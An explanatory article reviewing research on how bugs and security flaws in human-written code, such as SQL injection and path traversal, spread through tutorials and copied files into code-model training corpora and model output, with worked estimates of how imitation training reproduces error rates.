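# How errors in human code pass into code models and back into training data

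## Imitation training and the route from code to model and back

Code models are language models that write computer programs. They learn to program largely by predicting code that people have written, which contains bugs and security flaws. Some of these errors reappear in the code the models write. Programmers publish part of that code on the same websites where AI developers collect training data for later models, so a mistake can in principle pass from human code into a model's output and then back into training data. Researchers have measured some of these steps well and others hardly at all.

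SQL injection is a convenient flaw to follow along the route because it is simple and very common. Most websites keep their records in a database and fetch them with queries, which are commands written in a language called SQL. The quickest way to write a query is to paste the visitor's input straight into it. *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses that the American non-profit MITRE maintains, gives the example of a program that looks up items by owner and name. The program places the typed name between single quotation marks. This works for ordinary names, but if the name contains a single quotation mark, the database reads whatever follows as part of the command. A user who enters `name' OR 'a'='a` adds a condition that is always true and receives every item in the table, including other people's. A user who enters the surname O'Reilly breaks the query by accident.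 The usual repair is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the input to the database separately. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) still ranks SQL injection second.

Suppose a web tutorial contains the pasted-in version and readers copy it. *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (Unruh, Shastry and colleagues, 2017) traced the same flaw in eight projects on the code-hosting site GitHub to a single tutorial. Someone assembling training data then collects those projects along with millions of others, and cleaning does not reliably catch the flaw. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) found files with 6,947 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in the cleaned and deduplicated version of The Stack v2, a large open collection of code for training models. A model trained on such a collection learns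 that a line reading a visitor's input often precedes a line pasting it into a query. When a programmer asks for a registration page, the model may write the same two lines. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, illustrates defective generated code with such a page, a short Python program that puts the username, e-mail address and password directly into an SQL command. If the programmer misses the flaw and commits the program (saves it to the project's history) in a public project, the next round of data collection can pick it up.

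That journey is pieced together from separate findings. Many developers do not disclose their training data, and He and colleagues point out that without disclosure nobody can reliably trace an output to its sources. It is therefore very hard to document one particular flaw passing from human code into a model and back into training data.

### Terms

A demonstration is an example of human behaviour, here human-written code, that developers train a model to imitate. A demonstration can be wrong, so the tutorial's faulty query counts as a demonstration, as does the parameterised version. Imitation training adjusts the model to assign a high probability to what the demonstrator did next. The training corpus is all the text and code on which developers train the model.

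The base rate of errors is the share of demonstrations of a given task that contain a given flaw. If 20 of every 100 login pages in a corpus paste the password into the SQL query, the base rate of SQL injection for login pages is 20 percent. The rate is specific to one task and one flaw, so no single number gives the error rate of public code as a whole. Copying code can change the rate, since each copy that survives deduplication counts as another demonstration.

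A snippet is a short piece of code that someone publishes for others to reuse, for instance in a tutorial or a forum answer. A clone is a copy or near-copy of code in another file or project. Programmers who borrow a snippet tend to rename its variables, so a plain text search can miss the copies. Unruh and colleagues therefore searched for the grammatical structure of the tutorial code, with names and fixed values replaced by wildcards.

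CWE is MITRE's catalogue of types of weakness, such as CWE-89, SQL injection. A CVE is the public record of one specific vulnerability in one piece of software. The CVE Program's *About CVE* page describes a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. A flaw in a hobby project will usually have a CWE type but no CVE record, so a count of CVEs in a corpus probably understates the number of flaws.

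Static analysis uses a program to check code for flaws without running it, following the definition of *static code analyzer* in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute. It is practical to run on thousands of projects, but its results can be wrong. The structural search by Unruh and colleagues, itself a form of static analysis, found 820 places that resembled flawed tutorial code, and manual review confirmed a vulnerability in only 117 of them. Error rates based on static analysis alone therefore call for some caution.

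### How developers make a coding model

In 2021, OpenAI made *Codex* simply by taking a general language model from its GPT series and training it further on code from GitHub, a method that relies entirely on imitation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes the model.

Current models go through more stages of training, which the largest American developers describe only in outline. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, gives much more detail on the training of a coding model whose parameters anyone can download.

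Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a stretch of text or code, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Qwen's engineers continued this training from a general pretrained model on trillions of tokens, including GitHub code in 370 programming languages, from a corpus updated to the end of September 2025. They also included pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, arranged so that the model is given the code before a change and learns to predict the change. A corpus of public code therefore contains examples of people correcting errors as well as making them.

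Some of the training data at this stage no longer comes from people. The Qwen Team used one of its older models to rewrite web pages as clean text, write questions and answers, and work through programming tasks while the team recorded each step. The team used only as much of this synthetic data as it thought necessary, because it believed that too much would narrow the range of a model's responses.

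The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, is still imitation, but on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically a request together with a good answer. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, an automatic agent acted as the user and tried to run the code in candidate answers. The team discarded answers that did not work, and filtered one part of the data for security too. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the American company Arcee drew a large share of its coding examples from recorded sessions in which a coding agent edits files, runs them and reads the test results. These sessions are not demonstrations in the sense above, because no human produced the behaviour. The model still imitates them, so a flaw that the agent left in its code can pass on just as a human flaw can.

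In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes highly graded attempts more likely. The model doesn't have to match an author's next token. In coding, the grade often comes from unit tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. Some of Qwen's tasks involved writing secure code or repairing a vulnerability, and the team checked both function and security on these.

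The grade reflects only what the tests check. MITRE's faulty query, the running example, returns the right items for every ordinary name. A unit test that tries only ordinary names will therefore pass it, and reinforcement learning on that test will not discourage code that allows SQL injection. The source of the tests also matters. The Qwen Team used internal models to generate candidate tests for its single-answer tasks and kept those on which independently generated solutions agreed most. This would let through a mistake that most of the solutions share.

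Preferences are the other common source of grades. People or models compare answers, and training favours the kind they prefer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 reports that the company engages workers for preference selection, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning alongside software code and synthetic text. Learning from preferences is not imitation, but human error can enter here too, since a rater who overlooks the pasted-in query may well prefer the shorter program.

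Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning train a model to imitate, unlike reinforcement learning. In practice, imitation can also come after reinforcement learning. Qwen's engineers trained several specialist models, some of them with reinforcement learning, and then trained one general model to reproduce what the specialists could do. This last step, called distillation, is imitation with other models as the source.

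### Inherited errors and a model's own

A flaw in generated code need not come from a flaw in the corpus. Models sometimes call functions that do not exist in any library, and it would be odd to blame a demonstration for that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect errors even from a perfect corpus. They divide all plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contains only valid ones. They then turn the model into a classifier. Half the test items are valid examples from the training distribution and half are errors drawn at random; an item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their result is

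err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's outputs that are errors, err_iiv is the share of test items it misclassifies, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the data. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. If there are also many more ways to be wrong than right, the last two terms are close to zero, and the model's error rate is at least about twice its misclassification rate.

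The bound matters where the data offers no pattern to learn. Birthdays are the standard example. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear there only once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The exact name of an option in a little-used library seems to be the same sort of fact. The bound does not apply to a model that declines to answer, and later training can change the error rate. Still, the bound means that cleaning the corpus would not by itself make a model free of errors. Kalai and colleagues add that errors in the corpus may raise the rate further.

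Models can reproduce human errors even when they are able to write correct code. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) discusses an experiment that gave Codex prompts containing subtle bugs. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their results on clean and buggy prompts was wider. The paper's explanation is that bugs in public code tend to appear near other bugs, so a model that continues buggy code with more bugs is predicting its training data well. On this reading, the extra errors result from successful imitation, so getting better at prediction does not remove them.

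Some cases fall in between. He and colleagues show generated code that calls `urllib2`, a Python 2 library that Python 3 no longer includes. The programmers who wrote the original code made no mistake, but a model that copies it faithfully today produces a program that fails.

A single output rarely shows which kind of error it contains. For example, pasting input into a query is the shortest way to write one, so a model might do it without having seen many bad examples. The proper test is to train two models that differ only in whether the corpus contains the flaw, then check whether the flaw is rarer in the output of the model trained without it. He and colleagues found few studies that isolate one property of the data in this way while holding the model and the prompting constant.

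### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of the loop often treat separate claims as one. Jahanshahi and Mockus write that model output often contains bugs, which others then reuse to train further models, "thus propagating the problem". This is plausible, but it combines three claims that could be true or false independently, and they measured only the presence of flawed files in one corpus.

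One claim is that models reproduce human errors. To support it, a study has to connect a flaw in the output with the same flaw in the corpus, and ideally show that the output flaw depends on the one in the corpus. Most existing work does the first. For example, *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) found a widely copied flaw, which lets an attacker read files outside the intended folder, in 76 of 80 programs that chatbots wrote. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) checked whether models complete code with a known human bug or its known fix.

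Generated errors may also re-enter training data. Developers' own disclosures establish that model output does. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from three earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. It also lists source code, and web pages crawled up to May 2026, by which time many programmers had been publishing AI-written code for years. A developer knows which data it generated on purpose and can test it before use, whereas generated code from public websites usually arrives without a label. The summary gives no figure for how much flawed code comes from either source, so that remains to be shown.

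The remaining claim, that the loop makes errors more common, does not follow from the other two. Let *e* be the base rate of a flaw in human code, *g* its rate in generated code, and *s* the share of generated code in the next corpus. The new base rate is (1 − *s*)*e* + *sg*. With *e* at 20 percent and *s* at 30 percent, a model that reproduces the flaw exactly as often as people do leaves the base rate at 20 percent, no matter how many times the loop repeats. If the model's rate is 30 percent, the base rate rises to 23 percent. If testing and review bring the rate in published generated code down to 10 percent, the base rate falls to 17 percent. Whether the loop makes a flaw more common therefore depends on whether the generated code that reaches the corpus has that flaw more often than human code for the same task. The number of vulnerable programs can grow even while the base rate falls,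 if people publish far more code than they did when they had to write it themselves.

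## How faulty code spreads among programmers and into training corpora

How common a flaw is in human code depends on how often programmers make the mistake themselves and how often they copy it from others. Copying leaves traces, which researchers have used to follow faulty code from tutorials and forum answers into public projects, and from there into a large training corpus.

### A file server copied for fifteen years

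*Eradicating the Unseen*, by Jafar Akhoundali and three colleagues, follows a short program for Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The program serves the files in a public folder as a simple website. When a visitor requests a file, the program joins the path in the requested address to the path of the public folder, then reads the file at that location and sends it back. A path can contain steps that mean "go up one folder", and the program does not check whether the joined path still leads into the public folder. A visitor can therefore obtain files from other parts of the computer, including some that hold passwords or keys. MITRE's catalogue lists this weakness as CWE-22, path traversal. A short change to the program can fix it, either by rejecting any address that contains such a step or by checking that the final path is inside the public folder before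 reading anything.

The oldest copy the team found is a Gist from 2010, a page on GitHub for sharing a snippet. It has 543 stars (users' bookmarks) and 204 forks (copies under other users' accounts), unusually many for a Gist. In 2012 a developer commented that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, and somebody else tested the code and declared it safe. In 2018 one person again warned about the flaw, and another replied that this person had not understood the issue.

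By then the code had spread. A community-written document on Mozilla's developer site contained it from 2015 until someone fixed it in 2022. In late 2015 it also appeared in an answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which users have since edited several times without removing the flaw. Under another Stack Overflow question, in 2016, a developer suspected the problem but could not confirm it, and readers continued to treat the code as safe. One of these question pages has had more than 758,000 views. Several Node.js courses also taught the code, and one affected project belonged to a web development course at a leading American university.

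Akhoundali's team believes the warnings failed because developers tested the code with a web browser or with curl, a common command-line tool for fetching web pages. Both normally resolve the "go up one folder" steps in an address before sending it, so the dangerous request never reaches the server and the server appears to be safe. An attacker can use software that sends the address unchanged. This explanation is an inference about what the commenters did, but it fits the history well. The people who gave the warnings did not post a working demonstration, which would probably have settled the argument.

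To count the copies, the team searched GitHub for files containing a few telltale function names and collected 41,870 files from 40,546 projects. Static analysis flagged 8,397 of the files. The team then tried to start each flagged program in an isolated environment, but 3,908 would not start automatically. For each of the remaining 4,489, the team placed a file with random contents outside the public folder and requested it from the server. In 1,756 cases, the server returned the file.

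Unlike the structural search by Unruh and colleagues, a test of this kind cannot produce false alarms, but it misses some vulnerable projects. The researchers manually started the 30 most popular projects that had failed to run and found that 9 were vulnerable. They also did not examine forks, and the most popular project in their data had more than 5,200 of them. The number of vulnerable copies on GitHub is therefore higher than 1,756, and probably much higher.

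The team sent full details and a suggested fix to 464 projects, but only 63 of them, or 14 percent, repaired the flaw. Of the 31 very popular projects, which the researchers contacted privately, 13 repaired it. Some maintainers replied that they used the server only for development or testing, and two took the report for spam. Many projects no longer had a maintainer, and the researchers did not notify most of the abandoned or unpopular ones. A flawed file in an abandoned project may put few users at risk, but anyone who collects training data can still download it.

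Finally, the team asked eight chatbots (counting different modes of one product separately) to write a file server without outside libraries, ten times each, and tried to exploit the results. Of the 80 programs, 76 were vulnerable. When the team then asked for a secure version in the same conversation, 42 of the 80 still had the flaw. When the team asked for a secure server from the start, in separate conversations, 56 of 80 programs were vulnerable. The chatbots were of an older generation, including GPT-3.5, so these rates do not describe current models.

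The chatbots may have learned the popular snippet, but the researchers did not compare the output with any training corpus. As with the pasted-in query, the flawed version is also the simplest to write, so the chatbots could have produced it without learning it from the snippet. The researchers say it is unclear whether the GitHub projects or the teaching resources had the bigger effect on the models.

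### Snippets from Stack Overflow

Akhoundali's team chose its snippet after noticing it in several projects, so the case cannot show how common such copying is. Other researchers started from Stack Overflow as a whole.

*An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of Android apps by Fischer and colleagues (2017). Fischer's team collected security-related snippets from Stack Overflow, labelled some by hand as secure or insecure, and trained a classifier on those labels to judge the rest. They then searched 1.3 million apps for copies. They found security-related Stack Overflow code in 15.4 percent of the apps, and 97.9 percent of those, nearly 200,000 apps, had at least one insecure snippet. A single insecure copy was enough for an app to count, so the 97.9 percent does not measure the share of Stack Overflow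 snippets that are insecure.

Verdi and colleagues counted answers instead of apps and found a much lower rate. They started with 1,325 answers that contained C++ code and that files on GitHub linked to. Reviewers trained in secure C++ read all 2,056 distinct snippets in these answers. They judged 99 snippets to be vulnerable, spread across 69 answers, or about 5 percent of the total. These answers averaged more than 95,000 views.

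Such judgements are difficult. Before discussion, the three reviewers' agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and a larger group then settled the cases by majority vote. Some of the flaws are also hard to see. One answer contains a function that builds a random string by picking characters from a list of 62 letters and digits. The programmer's measure of the list's length also counts the invisible marker that ends every string in C, so the function picks from 63 characters. About once in 63 picks, it inserts the marker and the string ends there. A 20-character string would come out too short more than a quarter of the time, but someone who tried the function once or twice could easily miss this.

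The number of projects that copied the flawed answers is less certain. The Register's *Surprise! Copying crummy code from Stack Overflow leads to vulnerable GitHub jobs* reports 69 vulnerable snippets in 2,589 GitHub projects, based on an early version of the study. The abstract of the later version gives 99 snippets and 2,859 projects, but according to the body, 2,859 is the number of links from GitHub files to the 69 answers, and a programmer can link to an answer without copying the faulty part. When the researchers searched for distinctive fragments of the faulty code, they found 287 files that seemed to contain it. Programmers had corrected the flaw in 34 of these, and 253 still had it, so the number of confirmed copies is far smaller than the abstract's 2,859.

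The team also reported the problem to 174 projects and received 15 replies. None disputed the flaw. Two said they had fixed it, and eight preferred to keep the code, arguing that nobody could reach it from the internet.

Stack Overflow users go on editing answers for years, so a flawed answer may be fixed after programmers have copied it. Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security*, examined whether such fixes reach the people who copied the earlier code. They took 1.5 million snippets in Python, Java, JavaScript and C that users had edited at least once, and searched 11,479 popular GitHub projects for every version of them. They found copies in 2,824 projects. In 2,109 of these, at least one copy was older than the current version on Stack Overflow. They also compared the histories on both sites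 and found no sign that any project had updated a copied snippet after a change on Stack Overflow.

Most of the missed edits had nothing to do with security. Using a keyword search and a manual review, Jallow and colleagues confirmed 26 posts with fixes for bugs or vulnerabilities that 43 projects had missed. In one post, about the structured data format XML, the flawed version dates from February 2011. A developer added it to Apache Lucene-Solr, widely used search software, in January 2012. Almost ten years after the flawed version appeared, a commenter pointed out that it could let an attacker read confidential data, and a user corrected the answer in March 2021. Lucene-Solr still contained the flawed version when the team checked.

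Such long delays were normal. The team examined 29 cases in which someone had posted a warning. In 17 of them, the programmer had copied the code before the warning was posted, on average nearly three years before. In the other 12, the warning had been there for more than a year on average when the programmer copied the code. Reading the comments before copying would therefore have helped in fewer than half of the cases.

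Maintainers responded much better than in the file-server case, with 33 of the 43 projects repairing their code after the team notified them. Jallow and colleagues had picked popular projects and excluded archived ones, so a good response was likely. Still, the result suggests that in well-kept projects the old code survived mostly because nobody knew about the repair.

The study assumes that the code travelled from Stack Overflow to GitHub. The researchers counted only matches in which the Stack Overflow version was older, but both sites could have taken the code from a third source, such as a tutorial. As a check, they ran their matching procedure, without using the credits, on 315 pieces of code from files that credit a Stack Overflow answer. It matched 304 of them to a credited answer. This is reassuring, although programmers who give credit may not copy in the same way as those who don't.

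Results like these can also go out of date. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier studies of Stack Overflow code with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. The study by Verdi and colleagues was not among the six. The two that held up were both by Fischer and colleagues, including the 2017 study of Android apps, and concern the misuse of encryption functions in Java. Jallow and Bugiel suspect that the topic is so specialised that few users can spot and repair such mistakes.

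The largest reversal concerned a study of C and C++ snippets. Zhang and colleagues ran a static analysis program on data from 2018 and found weaknesses in 11,748 snippets. They concluded that editing generally makes code safer, because 30.1 percent of the flawed snippets with one revision had improved, as had 41.8 percent of those with three or more. Using data from 2022, Jallow and Bugiel found 30,254 flawed snippets, and the same two rates were only 3.1 and 7.4 percent.

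This comparison is imperfect. Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the analysis program and had to drop a filtering step because the original software was no longer available. Some of the increase may come from better detection. Either way, an error rate measured in one year with one tool is a poor guide to the errors in code that a model developer downloads several years later.

### Following whole files with World of Code

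Snippets are short and programmers adapt them, so it is hard to prove where a given copy came from. Whole files are easier to trace. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub and similar sites, stores each version of a file's content as a blob and identifies it by a hash, a string of characters computed from the content. Two files with the same content have the same hash, even in different projects, and changing a single space produces a different hash.

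*World of Code* (Ma, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes a research collection that uses these hashes to connect nearly all public open-source projects. To trace a faulty file, a researcher computes its hash and looks it up. The collection lists the commits that created this version in any project, and from these the researcher can find every project that has ever held it. It also lists the later commits that changed the file, each with its date, its message and the hash of the new version. If one project has repaired the file, the researcher can check which of the others adopted the repaired version, which changed the file differently and which left it alone.

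*Beyond Dependencies* (Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus, 2024) found that copying files between projects is very common, and that small projects as well as big ones serve as sources. Its method finds only exact copies and misses files that someone altered slightly before saving, so the true extent of copying is probably greater.

*The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2022) used World of Code to look for orphan vulnerabilities, which are flaws that survive in copied code after another project has found and fixed them. The researchers chose four known vulnerabilities in widely copied software. Three were in the image library libpng and the encryption library OpenSSL, including Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that could expose protected data. For these three, the table gives the number of projects whose current copy of the file was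 an older version, a repaired version, or a modified version that the researchers could not classify.

| Flaw | Repaired in | Older version | Repaired version | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| libpng | 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |
| OpenSSL (Heartbleed) | 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
| OpenSSL (CVE-2021-3449) | 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |

The libpng repair had been available for more than three years, yet fewer than 1 percent of the projects that the researchers could classify had it. The proportion was about the same for the 2021 flaw in OpenSSL, whose repair had only recently come out. The Heartbleed repair had spread much further. Its age may have helped, but the libpng case shows that a few years are not enough by themselves, and the enormous publicity around Heartbleed seems a likely reason. Of the 121 projects that still had the Heartbleed flaw, 113 had been inactive since before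 the repair was released.

These counts include many forks, which people often create only to propose a change and then forget. When the researchers merged related projects, the 1,614 fell to 132. The libpng count may also be too high because it treats every earlier version of the file as potentially vulnerable, and some versions may be older than the flaw. To check, Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus inspected 88 independent and recently active projects by hand. They confirmed the flaw in 82; the other six had deleted or repaired the file after World of Code last collected it. They offered a patch to all 82. Seven projects accepted it, one moved to a newer version of libpng, two declined and the rest did not answer within two weeks.

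Four cases are too few to estimate a general rate. Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) repeated the search with 3,615 known vulnerabilities, each of which a developer had fixed by changing a single file. Other projects had copied 83 percent of the vulnerable files, producing more than 3 million copies in about 719,000 projects. Programmers later replaced only 3.3 percent of the copies with the fixed version. They changed another 2.3 percent in ways the researchers could not classify and left the remaining 94.4 percent unchanged.

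Most of these projects are tiny. Half have seven commits or fewer, and 83 percent of those on GitHub have no stars. Repairs were more likely in projects with at least 100 stars, but even there, half of the flaws had remained for over three years.

The figure of 3 million may be too low, because it leaves out modified copies and any vulnerability whose repair touched several files, or too high, because it includes some versions from before the flaw existed. Reid, Rahkema and Walden caution that a project can contain a vulnerable file without being vulnerable, because it may never use the faulty part. That matters a great deal to the project's users but makes little difference to training, since a model learns from the text of a file whether or not anyone runs it.

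### The audit of The Stack v2

Deduplication can reduce a thousand identical copies of a file to one, so a faulty file that has been copied many times may appear only once in the training data. Snippets that programmers have pasted into otherwise different files are more likely to remain. A repaired file often differs from the faulty one by only a few lines, so a procedure that removes near-duplicates may keep the faulty version and discard the repaired one.

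Jahanshahi and Mockus used World of Code to find out which file versions had ended up in The Stack v2. They compared the full list of files with the list for a smaller edition, whose curators had removed near-duplicates and narrowed the collection to 17 programming languages. Both lists include each file's hash, so the researchers could check whether any project had later changed that exact version. If the later commit's message contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "error" or "issue", they counted the commit as a fix and assumed the earlier version was faulty. For most counts, they used a random sample of one in 128.

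| | Full edition | Smaller edition |
|---|---|---|
| File versions | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Share with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those that a fix commit changed | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Share that are first versions and never changed | 58.4% | 52.8% |

Both shares for the full edition happen to be 17.3 percent. Multiplying them suggests that a later fix exists for roughly 3 percent of that edition, or about 17 million file versions. For the smaller edition, the product is about 1.5 percent, or 1.3 million file versions. These figures are rough, partly because the researchers estimated the first share from a sample of files and the second from a sample of commits.

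Deduplication may explain why the smaller edition has a lower share of faulty files, as Jahanshahi and Mockus say, but the comparison does not establish this. The smaller edition had also gone through other filters, and the two lists overlapped by only 26 percent, although one would expect the larger list to contain the smaller one.

The researchers searched the whole smaller edition, not just a sample, for publicly recorded vulnerabilities and found the 6,947 CVEs mentioned earlier. Commits citing these CVEs had changed 19,944 file versions, or about one in 4,400. The share is small, but it covers only flaws with a CVE record that a programmer cited in the commit message. Most of the fixes had been available for years when the dataset came out in 2024. The median commit dated from June 2020, so the dataset's curators could have included the newer versions.

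Keyword matching makes all of these counts uncertain. A message containing "issue" may describe a requested feature, and many programmers fix bugs without using any of the listed words. Jahanshahi and Mockus read 20 randomly selected commits and found 3 that were not clearly fixes. With so few commits, the true share of false matches could plausibly be from about 3 to 38 percent. A genuine fix can also change several files when only one contained the flaw, and the method counts them all. The same applies to commits that cite a CVE.

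The researchers did not train a model on the data, and they acknowledge that there was still no direct evidence of the effect of such files on a model's output.

An audit that relies on later fixes also cannot detect a flaw that nobody has fixed. More than half of the file versions in each edition are first versions that no project ever changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that this code sees little use and is of lower quality, since first drafts are rarely free of errors, but they did not test the idea. The Node.js file server would be particularly hard to catch. Programmers pasted it into their own files and changed the names and style, so most projects probably have a version with its own hash, and the audit could not use a repair in one project to find the flaw in another. Akhoundali's team knew of repairs in only 63 projects. Most of the other 1,700 or so had no later fix for such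 an audit to find.

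## Why a model trained to imitate learns the error rate of its source

When programmers fix a bug, the old version usually stays in the project's history. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) notes that a training corpus can therefore contain both the buggy code and its repair, and that a model may learn either. In the simplest case, how often the model writes the buggy version depends on how often each version appears in the corpus.

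### The training loss

Imitation training minimises a quantity called the log loss. Let x be a context, meaning the code and text so far, and let y be the continuation that a programmer wrote. The model assigns this continuation a probability q(y | x). The loss is the average, over the whole corpus, of the negative logarithm of that probability:

L(q) = E[−log q(y | x)]

With natural logarithms, a continuation adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model assigned it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model assigned it 0.01. The formula doesn't measure whether the continuation was good. If a programmer pasted the visitor's input into an SQL query, the loss is still lower when the model assigned that query a higher probability.

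Suppose the corpus contains one context 1,000 times, and programmers continued it with flawed code 300 times and with sound code 700 times. If the model gives flawed code a total probability of q, the part of the loss that depends on q is

−0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

The slope of this expression is −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.3, where the loss is 0.61. A safer model that wrote flawed code only 10 percent of the time would have a higher loss, 0.76, and further training would push its error rate back towards 30 percent. As q approaches zero, the loss grows without limit because the model assigns almost no probability to something that programmers did 300 times.

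The same holds for any number of continuations. If p stands for the corpus frequencies and q for the model's probabilities, the loss is the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. The entropy measures how unpredictable the corpus is and does not depend on the model. The divergence is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies, including the frequencies of flawed code.

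This perfect imitator produces flawed code 30 percent of the time, unless a different sampling temperature changes the odds. In ten independent uses, the chance of getting flawed code at least once is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent.

No real model reaches the minimum loss, and Kalai and colleagues point out that matching the corpus exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. They also give a reason to expect a looser match, in which the model's total probability for a set of outputs is close to that set's share of the corpus. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for each output in the set by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to 1 again. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the model's total probability for the set minus the set's share of the corpus. If the two differ, a slight change in s would lower the loss, so there is still room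 for training to reduce it.

Kalai and colleagues apply this calculation to the outputs to which a model assigns the highest probability, but it also works for the set of flawed continuations. The calculation requires a model that can distinguish flawed code from sound code well enough to adjust one without the other. Such a model could predict individual lines poorly and still produce flaws about as often as its source.

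*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) provides some indirect evidence that models learn the error rate of their source. It reports that code smells, which are signs of poor design, correlate highly between human-written and model-written code, and suggests training data as the cause. The correlation could also arise because some tasks are hard for both people and models to code cleanly.

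### The effect of duplicates

Deduplication can change the error rate that a model learns, because each copy left in the training data counts as another demonstration. Suppose 250 of the 300 flawed continuations are copies of a single snippet. If deduplication keeps one of them, 51 flawed continuations remain beside the 700 sound ones, and the rate falls from 30 percent to 51 in 751, or 6.8 percent, even though nobody has corrected any code.

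Deduplication can also raise the error rate. Suppose the 300 flawed continuations all differ, while 650 of the 700 sound ones are copies of a single example in the official documentation and the other 50 differ. Deduplication then leaves 300 flawed and 51 sound continuations, and the error rate rises from 30 to 85 percent. Whether the rate rises or falls depends on which version people copied more.

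Both calculations assume that deduplication finds the copies. Deduplication would often miss a pasted snippet such as the Node.js file server, which would then keep most of its weight.

### How the surrounding code changes the rate

The probabilities that minimize the loss depend on the context. A model can lower its loss by using anything in the context that helps predict a flaw, including the quality of the preceding code.

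Suppose half of all programmers are careful and paste input into 10 percent of their queries, while the other half are careless and do so in 50 percent. The overall rate is 30 percent. If a file already contains one query with pasted input, the chance that its author is careless is five in six, because careless programmers write five times as many of these queries. The expected rate for the next query is then 43 percent. If the file instead contains one sound query, the expected rate is 24 percent. A model that matches the corpus makes the same adjustment, even though no label in the data identifies the careless programmers.

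*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) suggests that a model can learn to estimate players' skill solely by learning to predict the next token in records of chess games. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The paper hypothesizes that this estimate of skill influences which move the model selects.

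OpenAI's researchers looked for a similar effect in the 2021 Codex experiment mentioned earlier. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, they used 158 short Python tasks and wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them, with mistakes such as counting one item too many. Before each task they placed three solved examples, either all correct or all subtly wrong. The examples came from other tasks, so their bugs did not make the new task harder.

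Codex did worse when its prompt contained buggy examples, and an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. One alternative explanation is that the buggy examples confused the model because they were so unlike its training data. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" considers this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub has plenty of code with similar bugs.

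*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a test in which models had to finish functions whose first part contained a potential bug. On one set of tasks, the share of first attempts that passed the tests fell from 41–55 percent to 0.5–3 percent. This drop is hard to interpret because a model had to work around the bug to succeed at all. In some failures the model gave its usual completion, which suggests that it failed to detect the bug and was not imitating a careless author.

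Surrounding code still affects much newer systems. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project and asked a coding agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version of the task and lacked it in the other. The researchers then ran the finished program on an input known to trigger the flaw.

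Across 20 such pairs and five agents, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 to 42 percent. Warnings against copying bugs and general reminders about security narrowed the gap but did not close it for any agent. The study included only tasks for which similar code existed in the same project, so the average effect in everyday work is probably smaller.

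In another experiment, three agents wrote web applications in a folder that already held unrelated applications. Compared with an empty folder, the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell by 3.4 percentage points when the existing applications were insecure and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure. The effect was small and inconsistent when the existing applications had only types of flaw that the new application's tests did not cover.

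This last result counts against the careless-author explanation, at least for current agents. If an agent matched the general quality of the surrounding code, any kind of sloppy code should have made its own code worse, but the agents seem mostly to have copied specific patterns. When Sun and colleagues asked agents why they had written vulnerable C and C++ code, in 76.5 percent of cases the agents cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere. When asked to review their work, they identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases, so a lack of knowledge does not explain most of these errors. But developers train such agents with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, and a tendency to follow a project's conventions could come from either.

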